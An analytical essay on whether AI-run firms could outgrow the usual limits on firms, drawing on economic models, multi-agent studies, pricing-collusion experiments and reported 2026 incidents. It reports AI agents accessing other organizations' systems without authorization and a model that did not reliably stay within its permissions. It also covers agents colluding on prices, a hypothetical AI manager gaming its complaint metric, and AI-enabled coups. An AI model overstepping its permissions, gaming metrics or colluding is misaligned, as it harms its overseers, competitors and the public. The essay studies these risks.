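An empire can grow by conquest, so its size is a poor measure of how well it is run. A firm that wants a competitor's factory has to buy it or win over the competitor's customers, while an empire can take land, crops and workers by force. Conquest also gives people reasons to resist that customers and employees seldom have. Some of the limits on empires may therefore be much weaker for a firm that grows through voluntary trade.

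Empires also had no real equivalent of bankruptcy. Many ran out of money, but they could raise taxes, debase the coinage or seize property, and no court would have sold their provinces to a more efficient owner. A badly run empire could last a long time if its neighbors were weak and its subjects could not organize.

Taagepera also had far fewer cases than Daepp and colleagues, with complete histories for only 78 large states compared with data on more than 25,000 companies. Those states were not independent of each other. Han inherited Qin's institutions, the Mongols destroyed or absorbed several other empires on the list, and cavalry spread from one region to another. If cavalry was the main reason empires grew after 600 BC, then the growth of Persia and Qin largely resulted from the same invention.

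## What AI changes inside an organization

Relay riders and telegraphs let rulers send messages faster, but the people at either end could still think about only a few things at once and still had aims of their own. An organization that runs on AI might not have those limits.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews the main explanations for why firms stop growing and concludes that the obstacles "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People pass on what they know slowly and incompletely, whereas AI systems can exchange information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, so firms pay for supervision and bonuses, but designers might be able to give AI systems goals that leave them no reason to shirk.

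AI could also make it easier to manage many different businesses. If what an AI system learns in one industry helps it in another, a firm can expand without hiring managers who know the new business. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which the economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few that operate almost everywhere once one firm can maintain many different skills cheaply enough.

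### Copying the best staff

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a more detailed case in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which imagines AI systems that can do nearly any job a person can. A company could copy its best engineer's skill and judgment thousands of times, or copy a whole team that works well together. It would pay for training once and spread the cost over all the copies, so it could afford to teach them far more than any person has time to learn.

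AI would remove much of the difficulty that firms have in copying themselves. In the animal-breeding example, perfect copying raises average productivity by 10 percent in a generation instead of 1 percent. But every firm is then equally good, so selection can't raise productivity further until somebody finds a better method.

Copying spreads improvements quickly but does not produce them. Patel expects new methods to come from the lucky mistakes, experiments and inventions of a very large number of AI workers. Hadfield and Koh add that AI systems generate data as they work, and that a firm can use this data to improve all of them at once. That would create a feedback loop, though its speed would depend on how much the systems could still learn from each new batch of data.

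Patel also thinks copying would solve the shortage of managers' attention. Copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, and a central version could absorb everything the copies learned. He thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for the central version.

In the repair company from Garicano's model, copying would make it cheap to add managers. But that would add supervision, while the limit Kaldor described was on coordination. Thirty thousand copies that spend the morning on different problems know different things by lunchtime. If each writes a ten-page summary, the central system has 300,000 pages to read and still misses whatever the summaries leave out. Processing everything the copies saw would avoid those omissions but require far more computing. AI may therefore make attention much more plentiful,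 but still limited.

Patel suggests that the copies could skip language and exchange their internal representations directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In a footnote, he considers a reason to keep using language, which is that putting something into words forces the writer to work out what matters. He is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He also doubts that one firm would inevitably take over the economy, because a firm would still need profits and losses to correct its plans.

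### Why better workers need not mean bigger firms

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, separate two abilities in their model. Competence is how well workers do their tasks. Coordination is how well their output holds up as the firm grows, and it depends on things like communication and shared goals. In their worked example, output per worker in a firm with *m* workers is

L · e^(1.75·m/(1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(y − 1),

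where *L* is competence and *y* is coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor combines what workers gain by building on one another's work with what they lose by splitting their attention among more colleagues. If *y* is below 1, the loss is greater and this factor shrinks with size.

To find the most productive size, write *n* for 1 + *m* and take logarithms:

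ln L + 1.75·(1 − 1/n) − (1 − y)·ln n.

At the maximum, the slope with respect to *n* is zero, so 1.75/n² = (1 − y)/n. This gives n = 1.75/(1 − y), and the best size is

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1.

Competence doesn't affect the best size for a firm, because it multiplies output by the same amount at every size. The average person in the example has a coordination of 0.78. An AI that was a hundred times better than people at every task, but no better at coordinating, would still do best in firms of about seven copies.

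Better coordination does change the best size:

| Coordination (*y*) | Best size of firm | Output per worker at that size, if competence is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.91 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.94 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.71 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 5.75 as the firm grows |
| Above 1 | no limit | keeps rising as the firm grows |

Raising coordination from 0.97 to 0.999 makes the best firm about thirty times larger but only 15 percent more productive per worker. AI could therefore greatly raise the internal limit on size without making firms much more productive. Exceeding the best size also reduces output only slightly. In the example, two six-person firms of coders produce 59.5 units in total, and a merged firm of twelve produces 57.2, or 4 percent less. A merged firm in a real market might easily make up the difference by charging higher prices.

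Even when *y* is above 1, the gain from size can be modest. If *y* is 1.05, a large firm that becomes ten times larger produces about 12 percent more per worker. Nothing in the model makes one improvement bring the next one sooner, so the gains are not explosive.

Demand still limits a firm that has no internal ceiling. In the smaller of the example's two markets, customers will take at most 200 units, even at a price of zero. With a competence of 5 and a coordination of 1.05, eight AI copies could make more than that. As coordination improves further, the firm needs fewer copies to supply the whole market, so its workforce shrinks. In a very large market, by contrast, a single AI firm does almost all the production in the model once coordination is above 1. A firm that has filled one market can also enter another, if Hadfield and Koh are right about AI and new industries.

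Copies of one model also have a disadvantage compared with a varied human team. The coders in the example score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and the writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores at the two tasks, so its weaker skill limits it. A firm of only coders or only writers has a competence of 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks and has a competence of 5. This mixed firm can outproduce copies of an AI that scores 4 at both tasks, although that AI is more competent than any of the firm's members.

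Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to stop one firm from taking over in practice. They also call the formula a little "ad hoc", and its 1.75 is not a measurement.

More fundamentally, the model treats competence and coordination as separate, but a worker who understands a job better may also need fewer instructions and write clearer messages. If the two abilities improve together, ordinary progress in AI will increase firms' optimal size as well as their output.

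### Cheaper contracts and smaller firms

Coase noticed that the telephone could make firms smaller if it made dealing with outsiders cheap enough. Klein and Wieczorek (2026) make a similar argument about AI in *The Headless Firm*. They founded a company that builds AI infrastructure for businesses, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

Their argument starts with the cost of making different suppliers' software work together. Linking each of 100 suppliers directly to every other takes 4,950 links, and one more supplier adds another 100. If they all connect to a shared standard instead, they need only 100 links, and a new supplier adds one. AI can also translate between systems that store the same information differently. A company could then buy each small task from a specialist instead of employing people or running its own AI to do it.

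Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI also makes a firm easier to control from the top, which by itself would let firms grow, as in Williamson's model. But they think the outcome depends on how fast knowledge changes. Suppose a bank needs a legal research tool that costs $100,000 to update each time the rules change, while finding and checking an outside supplier costs $200,000 a year. If the rules change every month, the bank would spend $1.2 million a year updating its own tool. A specialist could spread that cost over 100 clients, so the bank would pay $12,000 toward the updates and $212,000 in all. If the rules change once a decade, updating its own tool would cost the bank $10,000 a year on average, so it should do the work itself. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect AI to shrink firms in fields like law, medicine and software but to enlarge them in logistics and manufacturing.

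The argument's weakest point is that AI lowers both the cost of updating the tool in-house and the cost of contracting, and it is hard to predict which will fall further. In the example, if AI lets the bank update its tool for $1,000, monthly changes cost $12,000 a year, and the bank no longer needs the specialist unless contracting has become even cheaper.

Klein and Wieczorek also concede that their structure fails when suppliers' work is closely connected, because someone then has to check each supplier's work against all the others', which takes 45 comparisons for ten suppliers. Even where the structure works, they expect a few enormous companies to run the shared standards and direct the work. They have not yet tested their predictions on a large body of business data.

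Some early evidence points to smaller firms. According to studies cited by Imas and colleagues, start-ups built around AI have 25 percent fewer employees and flatter hierarchies than similar start-ups. But employee counts leave out AI agents, so a company with twenty people and 2,000 agents would look tiny in employment statistics even though it might have as much work to coordinate as a large firm.

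### How well AI agents work together

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web and running code. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied teams of agents running on models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. They collected more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

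*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the causes of failures in a sample of just over 200 records. About 42 percent came from poorly specified tasks or agent roles, 37 percent from agents misunderstanding or working against one another, and 21 percent from inadequate checking. These problems are also common in human organizations. Imas and colleagues cite failure rates of 41 to 87 percent for teams of agents, but a single agent might also have failed many of the same tasks.

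Kim and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave teams and single agents the same total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per trial. Each agent in a team of four therefore had 1,200 tokens and had to use some of them for messages. One type of team needed about 44 rounds of reasoning, 6.2 times as many as a single agent. In teams of more than three or four, each agent had too little of the budget left to reason well.

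The damage depended on the task. According to Imas and colleagues' summary, teams did 39 to 70 percent worse than single agents on planning tasks in which each step relied on the one before. Yet when Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of the number of agents separately from other features, they could not distinguish it from zero. Adding agents seems to be harmful only when the task is hard to divide or when messages use up a fixed budget. The budget need not be fixed, because a company could give each additional agent its own.

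Imas and colleagues report that Ord (2026) estimated output to grow in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. A hundred agents would therefore produce only about 9 to 23 times as much as one. If we use those powers as the values of *y* in the formula for best size, the most productive AI firm has only two to four copies. Adding agents also produced roughly half as much gain as letting one agent reason for longer. But these estimates don't account for time. A hundred agents may finish overnight what would take one agent weeks, and many companies would pay a lot for that speed.

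Newer results are mixed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review from July, found that adding agents, tools or reasoning effort does not consistently help and sometimes makes a system less reliable, while fixing a specific, well-understood fault usually works much better. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), several agents tried the same task separately, and another agent then searched their full records and combined the best parts. This design beat every method it was compared with across six benchmarks and three models. A well-organized group can therefore get more out of parallel work, but the agents attempting the task never had to divide it up or talk to one another.

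*The Six Sigma Agent* quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models would be "insufficient" to prevent all these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organization. That was an untested prediction about later models. The closest thing to an update comes from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, which has run thousands of agents at once on unsolved mathematical problems. In a September 2026 interview cited by Imas and colleagues, he said that agents trained as a team tend to end up working independently instead of dividing the labor. He credited coordination with less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. This is one researcher's judgment, but it suggests that coordination was still a weakness in models much stronger than those Cemri and colleagues studied. Nobody seems to have repeated the earlier experiments on the best models of late 2026, so we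 can't tell how much the failure rates have fallen.

### Copies make the same mistakes

*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes making AI systems more reliable by giving several agents the same task and accepting the majority's answer. If five agents are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if the agents are copies of one model and share a mistake that affects 5 percent of questions, adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 5 percent.

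Hadfield and Koh warn that such shared errors could spread through a whole firm, or through many firms that use the same model. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in share value in 15 minutes.

Talking to one another may not help the copies find their mistakes. In Shaw's experiments with human groups, someone other than the proposer usually rejected a wrong suggestion. But *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which one agent's correct view disappeared after the agents criticized one another's answers. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones passed on a confident estimate without checking whether any real evidence supported it. These individual cases do not show how often such errors occur.

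To catch errors, a firm could use several different models so that their mistakes differ. But copies of one model can share work easily because they are identical, so the more a firm varies its models, the more it brings back the misunderstandings that copying was supposed to remove.

### Agents that share the wrong goal

Selective intervention failed in Williamson's account because a division manager's interests differed from the firm's. An AI manager with the firm's goals would have no reason to wear out the machines to raise this year's profit, or to resent a change in the accounts. Head office could then limit its interventions to cases where they helped, and one of the strongest arguments for an internal limit on a firm's size would disappear.

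This depends on giving the AI the right goals. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to writing a contract. A designer can't specify in advance how an AI should behave in every situation, just as a contract can't cover every situation, so the AI may learn to pursue something slightly different from what the designer wanted. Suppose a delivery company trains an AI manager to reduce complaints, and it learns to make the complaint form hard to find. If a hundred human managers ran the company's branches, a few might try this and a colleague might object, but a hundred copies of the AI might all do it on the same day.

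Good coordination can even make this worse. Hundreds of the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 break-in coordinated on an attack that nobody had authorized.

Internal rivalry could also return. Patel suggests that an AI firm might give more money and computing power to the departments that perform best. If so, each department's AI would get more resources by looking successful, whether or not it was, and the firm would face influence costs again.

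Patel thinks the worst principal-agent problem would be between the company and its shareholders, because the AI executives would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. This problem might not limit the firm's growth. Conflicting goals hold back human firms partly because employees work against each other and waste resources. If all the AI agents pursue the same wrong goal, they can still be very efficient, so the firm could grow quickly while its owners lost control of it.

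Keeping people in charge of final decisions would reduce that danger, but it may become expensive. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of a chain of decision-makers, each of whom may correct earlier errors or add new ones. The best person or system to go last is the one with the highest rate of correcting errors relative to its rate of adding them. An AI that corrects 60 percent of errors and spoils 2 percent of correct decisions has a ratio of 30, while a human manager who corrects 30 percent and spoils 3 percent has a ratio of 10. A firm that cared only about accuracy would then let the AI make the final decision.

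### Can AI do the planners' job?

If AI made attention plentiful and gave managers no reason to lie, central planning might work better than it did in the Soviet Union. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot, because it can turn local know-how into data and let a central office process far more of it. In Hayek's example of a ship about to sail half empty, an AI system on board could report the free space immediately, and a central system could compare it with every waiting cargo.

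Klein and Wieczorek disagree. They think no central planner, human or AI, can process all the information in a large, fast-moving system, and that independent firms will always respond to local changes sooner. This objection is weaker against an AI firm than against a Soviet ministry, because the firm could let local copies of its AI make decisions without waiting for the center.

Hayek's problem is harder to solve when the knowledge does not exist yet. A planner can record how many coats people bought in Smolensk last winter, but not how many they would buy of a design nobody has made. Somebody has to make the coat and risk a loss to find out. An AI planner could run such experiments too, but it would still need a measure of success it had not set itself. Market prices provide one, but AI could make them less reliable. Hadfield and Koh point out that if AI systems do people's shopping, independent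 mistakes will mostly cancel out, but a shared bias toward certain sellers would make prices reflect what people want less accurately.

Faster computers also help with planning less than we might expect. If computing time grows with the size of a plan as Shalizi estimates, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a plan only about seven times as large. AI may also increase the number of products by helping firms invent new ones. If the number of products grew tenfold while computers became a thousand times faster, finding the best plan would take about three times as long as before.

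## Which external checks would still bind an AI-run organization

However well an AI planner worked inside a firm, the firm would still have to deal with people outside it. How much power those people had over the firm would depend partly on who was in charge.

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses AI to order its stock. Its managers still make the decisions, and a court can question them. If AI systems take over most of the work and the management, the chain becomes an AI-run firm. It still has owners, a bank account and a license, so a court can fine it, and customers can still go elsewhere. But there may be nobody inside who can explain its decisions or object to them.

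Suppose the AI breaks into a supplier's computers against its owner's instructions. The law doesn't treat an AI system as a person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no property to seize. A court can punish the owner or the developer, but somebody has to cut off the system's computers or money to stop the system itself. Hadfield and Koh list the legal boundary of the firm and the legal rules for AI agents among the questions economists have yet to work out.

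### Can a small lead compound?

Competition stops limiting a firm once nobody can catch up with it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how a country might gain such a lead and, more briefly, how a company might. It describes its conclusions as tentative.

If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI lets each economy turn its output into more workers, a larger economy may also grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

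Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − k·Y₀·t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and *k* is such that the larger one's output would become infinite after ten years:

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

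Real growth would have to depart from the equation before it reached infinity, but the leader could be far ahead by then.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. A country with a quarter of the world's output could not do so by itself, because the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster. It would first need more than half of the world's output, either alone or with allies.

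Forethought considers copying a stronger objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, while other countries can take apart its robots or train their own AI on its AI's answers. To prevent this, the leader would have to give up many profitable sales that its own companies would be competing to make. Forethought thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying.

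It considers success by a single company less likely, but still plausible. The company would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would then have to overtake the rest of the world's physical capital, worth about $400 trillion, before it lost that monopoly. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that could double their number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If each doubling took a year, as Forethought estimated for the period just after AI matched human abilities, its rivals would have nearly nine years to catch up. In a later note, Forethought called the faster case more plausible if the company had first used AI to improve its software much further.

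The outcome therefore depends on whether a lead in AI lasts long enough to build factories with it. Recent leads have been short. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of AI models into one index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks.

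Models that anyone can download and run also trailed the best private models by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI's index for January to spring 2026. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

These figures make it hard to argue that any AI company was pulling away from its competitors. But they count models rather than companies, so a company that replaces its own best model may lead for longer than they suggest. They may also miss systems that a company keeps for internal use.

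The gap in capability can also grow while the delay in months stays the same. If the work an AI can do doubles every year, a four-month lead makes the leader about 26 percent better. If it doubles every two months, the same lead makes the leader four times as good. *Decisive Economic Advantage* adds that a follower can match the leader's models and still be far behind in data centers and in putting AI to use. RAND, a research institute, says debates about whether an early lead would last often rely on competing intuitions. Epoch's data are better than intuition, but they come from a period when people still did much of the research.

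### High prices without an agreement

Firms that keep up with one another may still not compete hard. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which tries different actions and gradually favors those that have produced the best results. They learned to charge more than the competitive price without being told to cooperate. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds before both raised their prices again.

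Those programs needed a long and costly training period, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the experiment with language models, which need no special training. Two AI agents each set the price for one firm over 300 rounds, with instructions to maximize that firm's long-run profit. Each was given the other's prices, but they could not send messages, and neither was told that its competitor was an AI.

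The experiment's demand equation shows how much the firms could gain by keeping prices high. In its simplest version, each unit costs $1 to make. Under ordinary competition, both firms charge about $1.47 and earn about $22 a round. A monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92 and earn about $34 a round from each. If both firms charged that price, either could raise its own profit to about $41 by cutting its price to $1.66, but only until the other responded. That gain of about $7 is less than the firm would lose in a single round of ordinary competition, so a firm that expects retaliation has good reason to leave its price alone.

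The agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should protect profits, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were much higher with the first version, and the firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. The main experiment used GPT-4, but the results held with the much more capable GPT-5.2.

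The agents also wrote plans for their next round, which let the researchers test whether worry about price wars raised prices. They went back to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. When the agent continued, it set a substantially higher price. Worry about price wars was therefore part of the cause, though probably not all of it, since only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans used the phrase.

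AI agents can also divide up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of each of several products to sell and ended up splitting the products among themselves instead of competing in all of them.

Real markets have more than two firms, and new ones can enter, so these experiments do not show how much prices would rise in practice. Some evidence comes from German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both had adopted the software but not if only one had. The stations were not using language models, but the pattern is what we would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

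Collusion of this kind would not help one firm outgrow the others, because each firm holds back its own sales. As with the old cartels, it does more to reduce the competitive pressure on firms to improve than to weaken the limit competition puts on their size.

### What antitrust law could still do

Crane (2024) argues in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* that AI will make antitrust bans on collusion and exclusion hard to enforce. The ban on collusion applies only when competitors have made an agreement. If two companies each tell their own AI to maximize profit, and the AIs learn separately to keep prices high, nobody has agreed to anything, and trying to maximize profit is legal.

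His example of exclusion is an AI-controlled ice cream machine on a beach. Suppose each ice cream costs $1 to supply and the machine normally charges $4. Its AI learns that profits are highest if it drops the price to $1.10 whenever another seller appears. A seller whose ice creams cost $1.20 soon gives up, and the price returns to $4. Courts generally treat low prices as illegal only if they are below cost, and the machine never charged less than that. Crane expects such cases to become common because automation shifts spending toward equipment and software, so one more unit costs almost nothing to make and hardly any price is below cost.

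Crane thinks merger law will last longest, because two companies have to ask permission to combine no matter how they set prices. But a firm can grow without merging, and he compares ordering such a firm to stay small to "telling an elephant to stop growing". He also thinks voters would lose interest in breakups if they had to give up better medicines and much cheaper goods. He thinks breaking up Standard Oil and AT&T did consumers little harm because companies in those industries stopped gaining from size fairly early in their growth.

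That prediction depends on AI firms continuing to gain from size, and the experiments with teams of agents give some reason to doubt that they will. Crane accepts that the gains from more data may level off, but he expects AI firms to keep expanding by applying what their systems learn in one industry to the next.

Crane suggests regulating the goals an AI is given instead of relying on competition. A regulator could require a firm's AI to seek the good of customers as well as profit. He reasons that human managers have hidden motives but visible actions, whereas an AI's goal is written down and only its reasoning is obscure.

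In the pricing experiments, both versions of the instructions gave the agents the same goal, yet one led to much higher prices. A regulator who read only the goal would have missed the difference. An AI may also have learned a different goal from the written one, as with the delivery company's AI manager that hid the complaint form.

Testing how the AI behaves would be more informative. Fish and colleagues could return to any round of a simulation, change one sentence and watch what happened next. No investigator can do that with a human manager, so in this respect an AI-run firm might be easier to investigate than an ordinary one, if the authorities could get access to its systems.

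Officials have begun to respond. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But the main measures so far concern software that competitors share. The department sued RealPage in 2024, accusing it of using landlords' private data to help them raise rents, and in November 2025 the company agreed to a proposed settlement that limits the data it can use. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also restricts shared pricing software. Neither the settlement nor the law clearly covers the case that worries Crane, in which firms' separate AIs learn to keep prices high.

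### When there is nobody left to refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about how people could use AI to seize control of a country. In the past, anyone who tried this needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a small group could seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

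More than 700 OpenAI employees could force the return of their chief executive by signing a letter in which they threatened to quit, because the company was worth little without them. An AI-run firm would have no employees who could make that threat.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers build AI systems that refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, and that developers check these systems for hidden loyalties. In a firm, an AI that refused to falsify safety records could be a stronger check than an employee who refused, because the firm could not get around it by asking another copy. But whoever can retrain the AI may be able to train it to comply. Outsiders could rely on this check only if they could verify how the AI would behave.

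Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence without anyone staging a coup. States, markets and cultures serve people partly because these systems depend on them. A government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxing workers has a strong reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI takes over most work and 80 percent of revenue comes from a few AI companies, the government has more reason to please those companies and less to please its citizens.

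There is little direct evidence for this argument because it is about incentives that might change over decades. Being needed does not guarantee people influence. The East India Company depended on taxes from Bengal, but the people who paid them had hardly any say in what it did. People can also have influence without being productive. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians in democracies avoid offending them because they vote. Voting rights could therefore protect people whose labor nobody needs, as long as governments keep holding fair elections and obeying the results.

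### Can legislation keep up?

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), lawmakers have since postponed the act's main duties for high-risk AI systems, the first of which will apply from December 2027. That is more than six and a half years after the proposal, long enough for about fifty models to lead Epoch's index if each led for seven weeks.

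The comparison is somewhat unfair to legislators, because a law does not have to mention any particular model. A rule that makes companies pay for the damage they cause can apply to a system that nobody imagined when the rule was written. Rules that depend on technical details are much more likely to be out of date by the time they take effect.

An essay in Just Security describes the problem as a dilemma that the scholar David Collingridge first set out. A new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but control is slow and expensive by the time the harm is clear. Governments also worry that strict rules will drive research to other countries.

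Governments can act quickly if they are willing to accept the cost. Just Security cites China's campaign against its own technology companies from 2020 to 2023, which wiped trillions of dollars off their market value, and doubts that the US or the EU would tolerate such losses. A government that depended on a few AI companies for revenue would presumably be even more reluctant.

AI could also affect what voters want. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more impressive because people had to give up money, not just say they had changed their minds.

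Outside an experiment, a campaign first has to get people's attention, and its opponents can use AI too. The study is therefore weak evidence that a company could talk voters out of regulating it. The danger would be greater if one company had much better AI than everyone else, or if most people got their political information from its products.

### Chips, electricity and money

AI-run firms may depend more heavily than human firms on a few physical resources. If a consulting firm's offices lose power, its staff can work from home. An AI-run competitor that used 50,000 chips, each drawing a kilowatt including cooling, would need 50 megawatts at all times and would stop working as soon as the utility disconnected it. It would also need a large building where the neighbors would accept one, and dozens of American cities have voted to restrict data centers.

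Advanced chips come from a supply chain with several bottlenecks. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips. Forethought doubts that any country could make such chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. These bottlenecks give the countries that host these companies some power over AI developers, and the United States already limits sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security notes that chips suit regulation because, unlike software, they are physical objects that inspectors can examine.

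But suppliers normally want their customers to grow. A chip maker can charge an AI firm high prices and take much of its profit, but it has no commercial reason to cut the firm off. These dependencies therefore limit a firm mainly if a government chooses to use them. A leading company could also use them against its rivals. Forethought suggests that such a company might protect its lead by buying up most of the world's computing power.

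The need for outside money is a similar limit. A company has to pay for a data center before it earns anything from it, so investors can demand changes or refuse to fund it. This limit doesn't bind a company that earns enough to do without investors, as Meta did.

All of these limits could weaken if AI companies designed their own chips and built their own power stations. That would take years with today's construction methods. A company that tried to replace ASML would also leave a valuable partner to its competitors.

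An AI system acting without its owner's authority would probably find physical dependence the hardest limit to escape. It has to run on somebody's computers, and that person can switch them off after noticing what is happening. The check therefore depends on how quickly people notice.

### Will slow institutions hold AI back?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to slow the effects of AI even if the technology improves quickly. They cite their earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, which listed about fifty uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail. One hospital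 tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

They also argue that some learning cannot happen quickly. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to expand road tests gradually to avoid killing people. Drug trials and economic policies also put people at risk, and society will not let an AI run a thousand such experiments at once, however clever it is.

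The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may reject a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without formal approval. The paper also points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so future AI systems will not need decades of tests if they learn as much from each hour of experience as people do.

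Some of this disagreement comes from counting different things. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still makes the decision and takes the blame if it goes wrong. Widespread use of this kind does not show that hospitals are ready to let AI run them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but time spent using it made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

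The AI Futures Project's better argument is that an explosion would begin in AI companies, not hospitals. It expects these companies to use AI to improve AI, which requires no medical license and few permits. Institutions could then delay what an AI-run firm sells to the public without slowing its self-improvement. They could constrain the firm again once it wanted to test drugs or build factories, unless it had become good enough at politics to get the rules changed.

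Slow adoption could weaken competition by giving the least cautious firm an advantage. If most firms are cautious and take twenty years to reorganize around AI, a firm that does it in two will spend many years facing competitors that have not yet done so.

### How companies and regulators responded in 2026

In 2026, AI agents belonging to leading developers accessed other organizations' computer systems without permission. Although people, not AIs, still ran these developers, the response to these incidents is some evidence about which checks work.

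An outsider noticed the most serious case first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI could stop the agents, but it learned what they had done only after Hugging Face reported the attack. Security teams at other organizations may therefore be an important check on AI systems that act without authority.

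OpenAI then limited itself by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its largest planned training run on August 28. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) describes a broader pause, which OpenAI had announced by late September after further incidents. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The second pause suggests that the first had not solved the problem.

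No court or regulator ordered either pause. OpenAI may still have been thinking of lawsuits, new laws or nervous customers, so we cannot tell how much of its caution came from outside. The pauses show that a leading company will sometimes slow down despite strong competition, but they are not evidence that anyone could have forced it to.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a release costs a company sales and protects the public from a faulty product. It does less to limit self-improvement, because the company can still use the model for its own research. The broader pause did more, because it also covered internal use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools such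 as web access.

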